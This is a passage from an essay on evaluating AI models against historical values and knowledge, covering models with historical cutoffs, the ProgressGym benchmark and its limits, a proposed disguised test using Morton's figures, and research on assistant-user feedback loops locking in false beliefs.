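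Researchers are extending the method to values and to other languages. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people question Talkie and then predict its verdicts and reasons on 12 moral questions. This measures how well people can understand the model, but not how well the model represents 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, which could eventually allow dated tests outside the British and American books that dominate the English models' training data.

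For now, disguising the evidence may work better. Testers could give a strong modern model Morton's figures with the races renamed as five populations of an unfamiliar animal, and ask whether the ranking of intelligence follows. This would give the model fewer clues to the right answer without weakening its reasoning. It might still identify the figures, so testers would have to alter them slightly and ask afterwards whether it could name the source.

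*ProgressGym* (2024) is the most ambitious attempt so far to train AI on the direction in which human values change. It further trains Llama 3 on text from each of nine centuries, producing one model per century to stand in for the people of that time. It then uses a 5,104-item questionnaire to summarize each model's values as 19 scores. An assistant has to keep up with these values as they change from century to century, predict how they will change next, or interact with the century models without holding back that change.

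Qiu and colleagues compare assistants that follow each century's preferences with others that project the recent trend forward. With one training method, the best projecting version scored 29.5 on prediction and the best following version scored 23.3. With another, following scored slightly higher, at 31.7 to 31.3. First-order projection, the simplest kind, never scored highest. The researchers call these results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and find that the models standing in for each century reflect historical trends in values only to a limited degree.

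*ProgressGym* would be a poor test of the four designs even if the stand-ins were better. The stand-ins start from a model trained on modern text, so hindsight is built in. Each step covers a century, so a single nineteenth-century model combines the views of slaveholders and abolitionists. The questionnaire measures values, but the dissenters of 1855 also needed help with claims of fact. The scoring treats movement towards later centuries' values as progress. Polygenism was gaining support in the United States in the early 1850s, so an assistant that projected the trend forward from 1855 might have expected it to become the accepted view.

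Its third task, in which the assistant and the people influence each other, has held up better as an idea. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how this loop can leave a whole population confident in a false belief when people trust the assistant too much and the assistant learns from what they then write. In the simulations, opinions became less varied before the false belief took hold. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found that users' ideas became less varied after the release of new model versions, which they take as partial support. If they are right, a developer could watch for falling variety as an early warning without knowing which belief is false.
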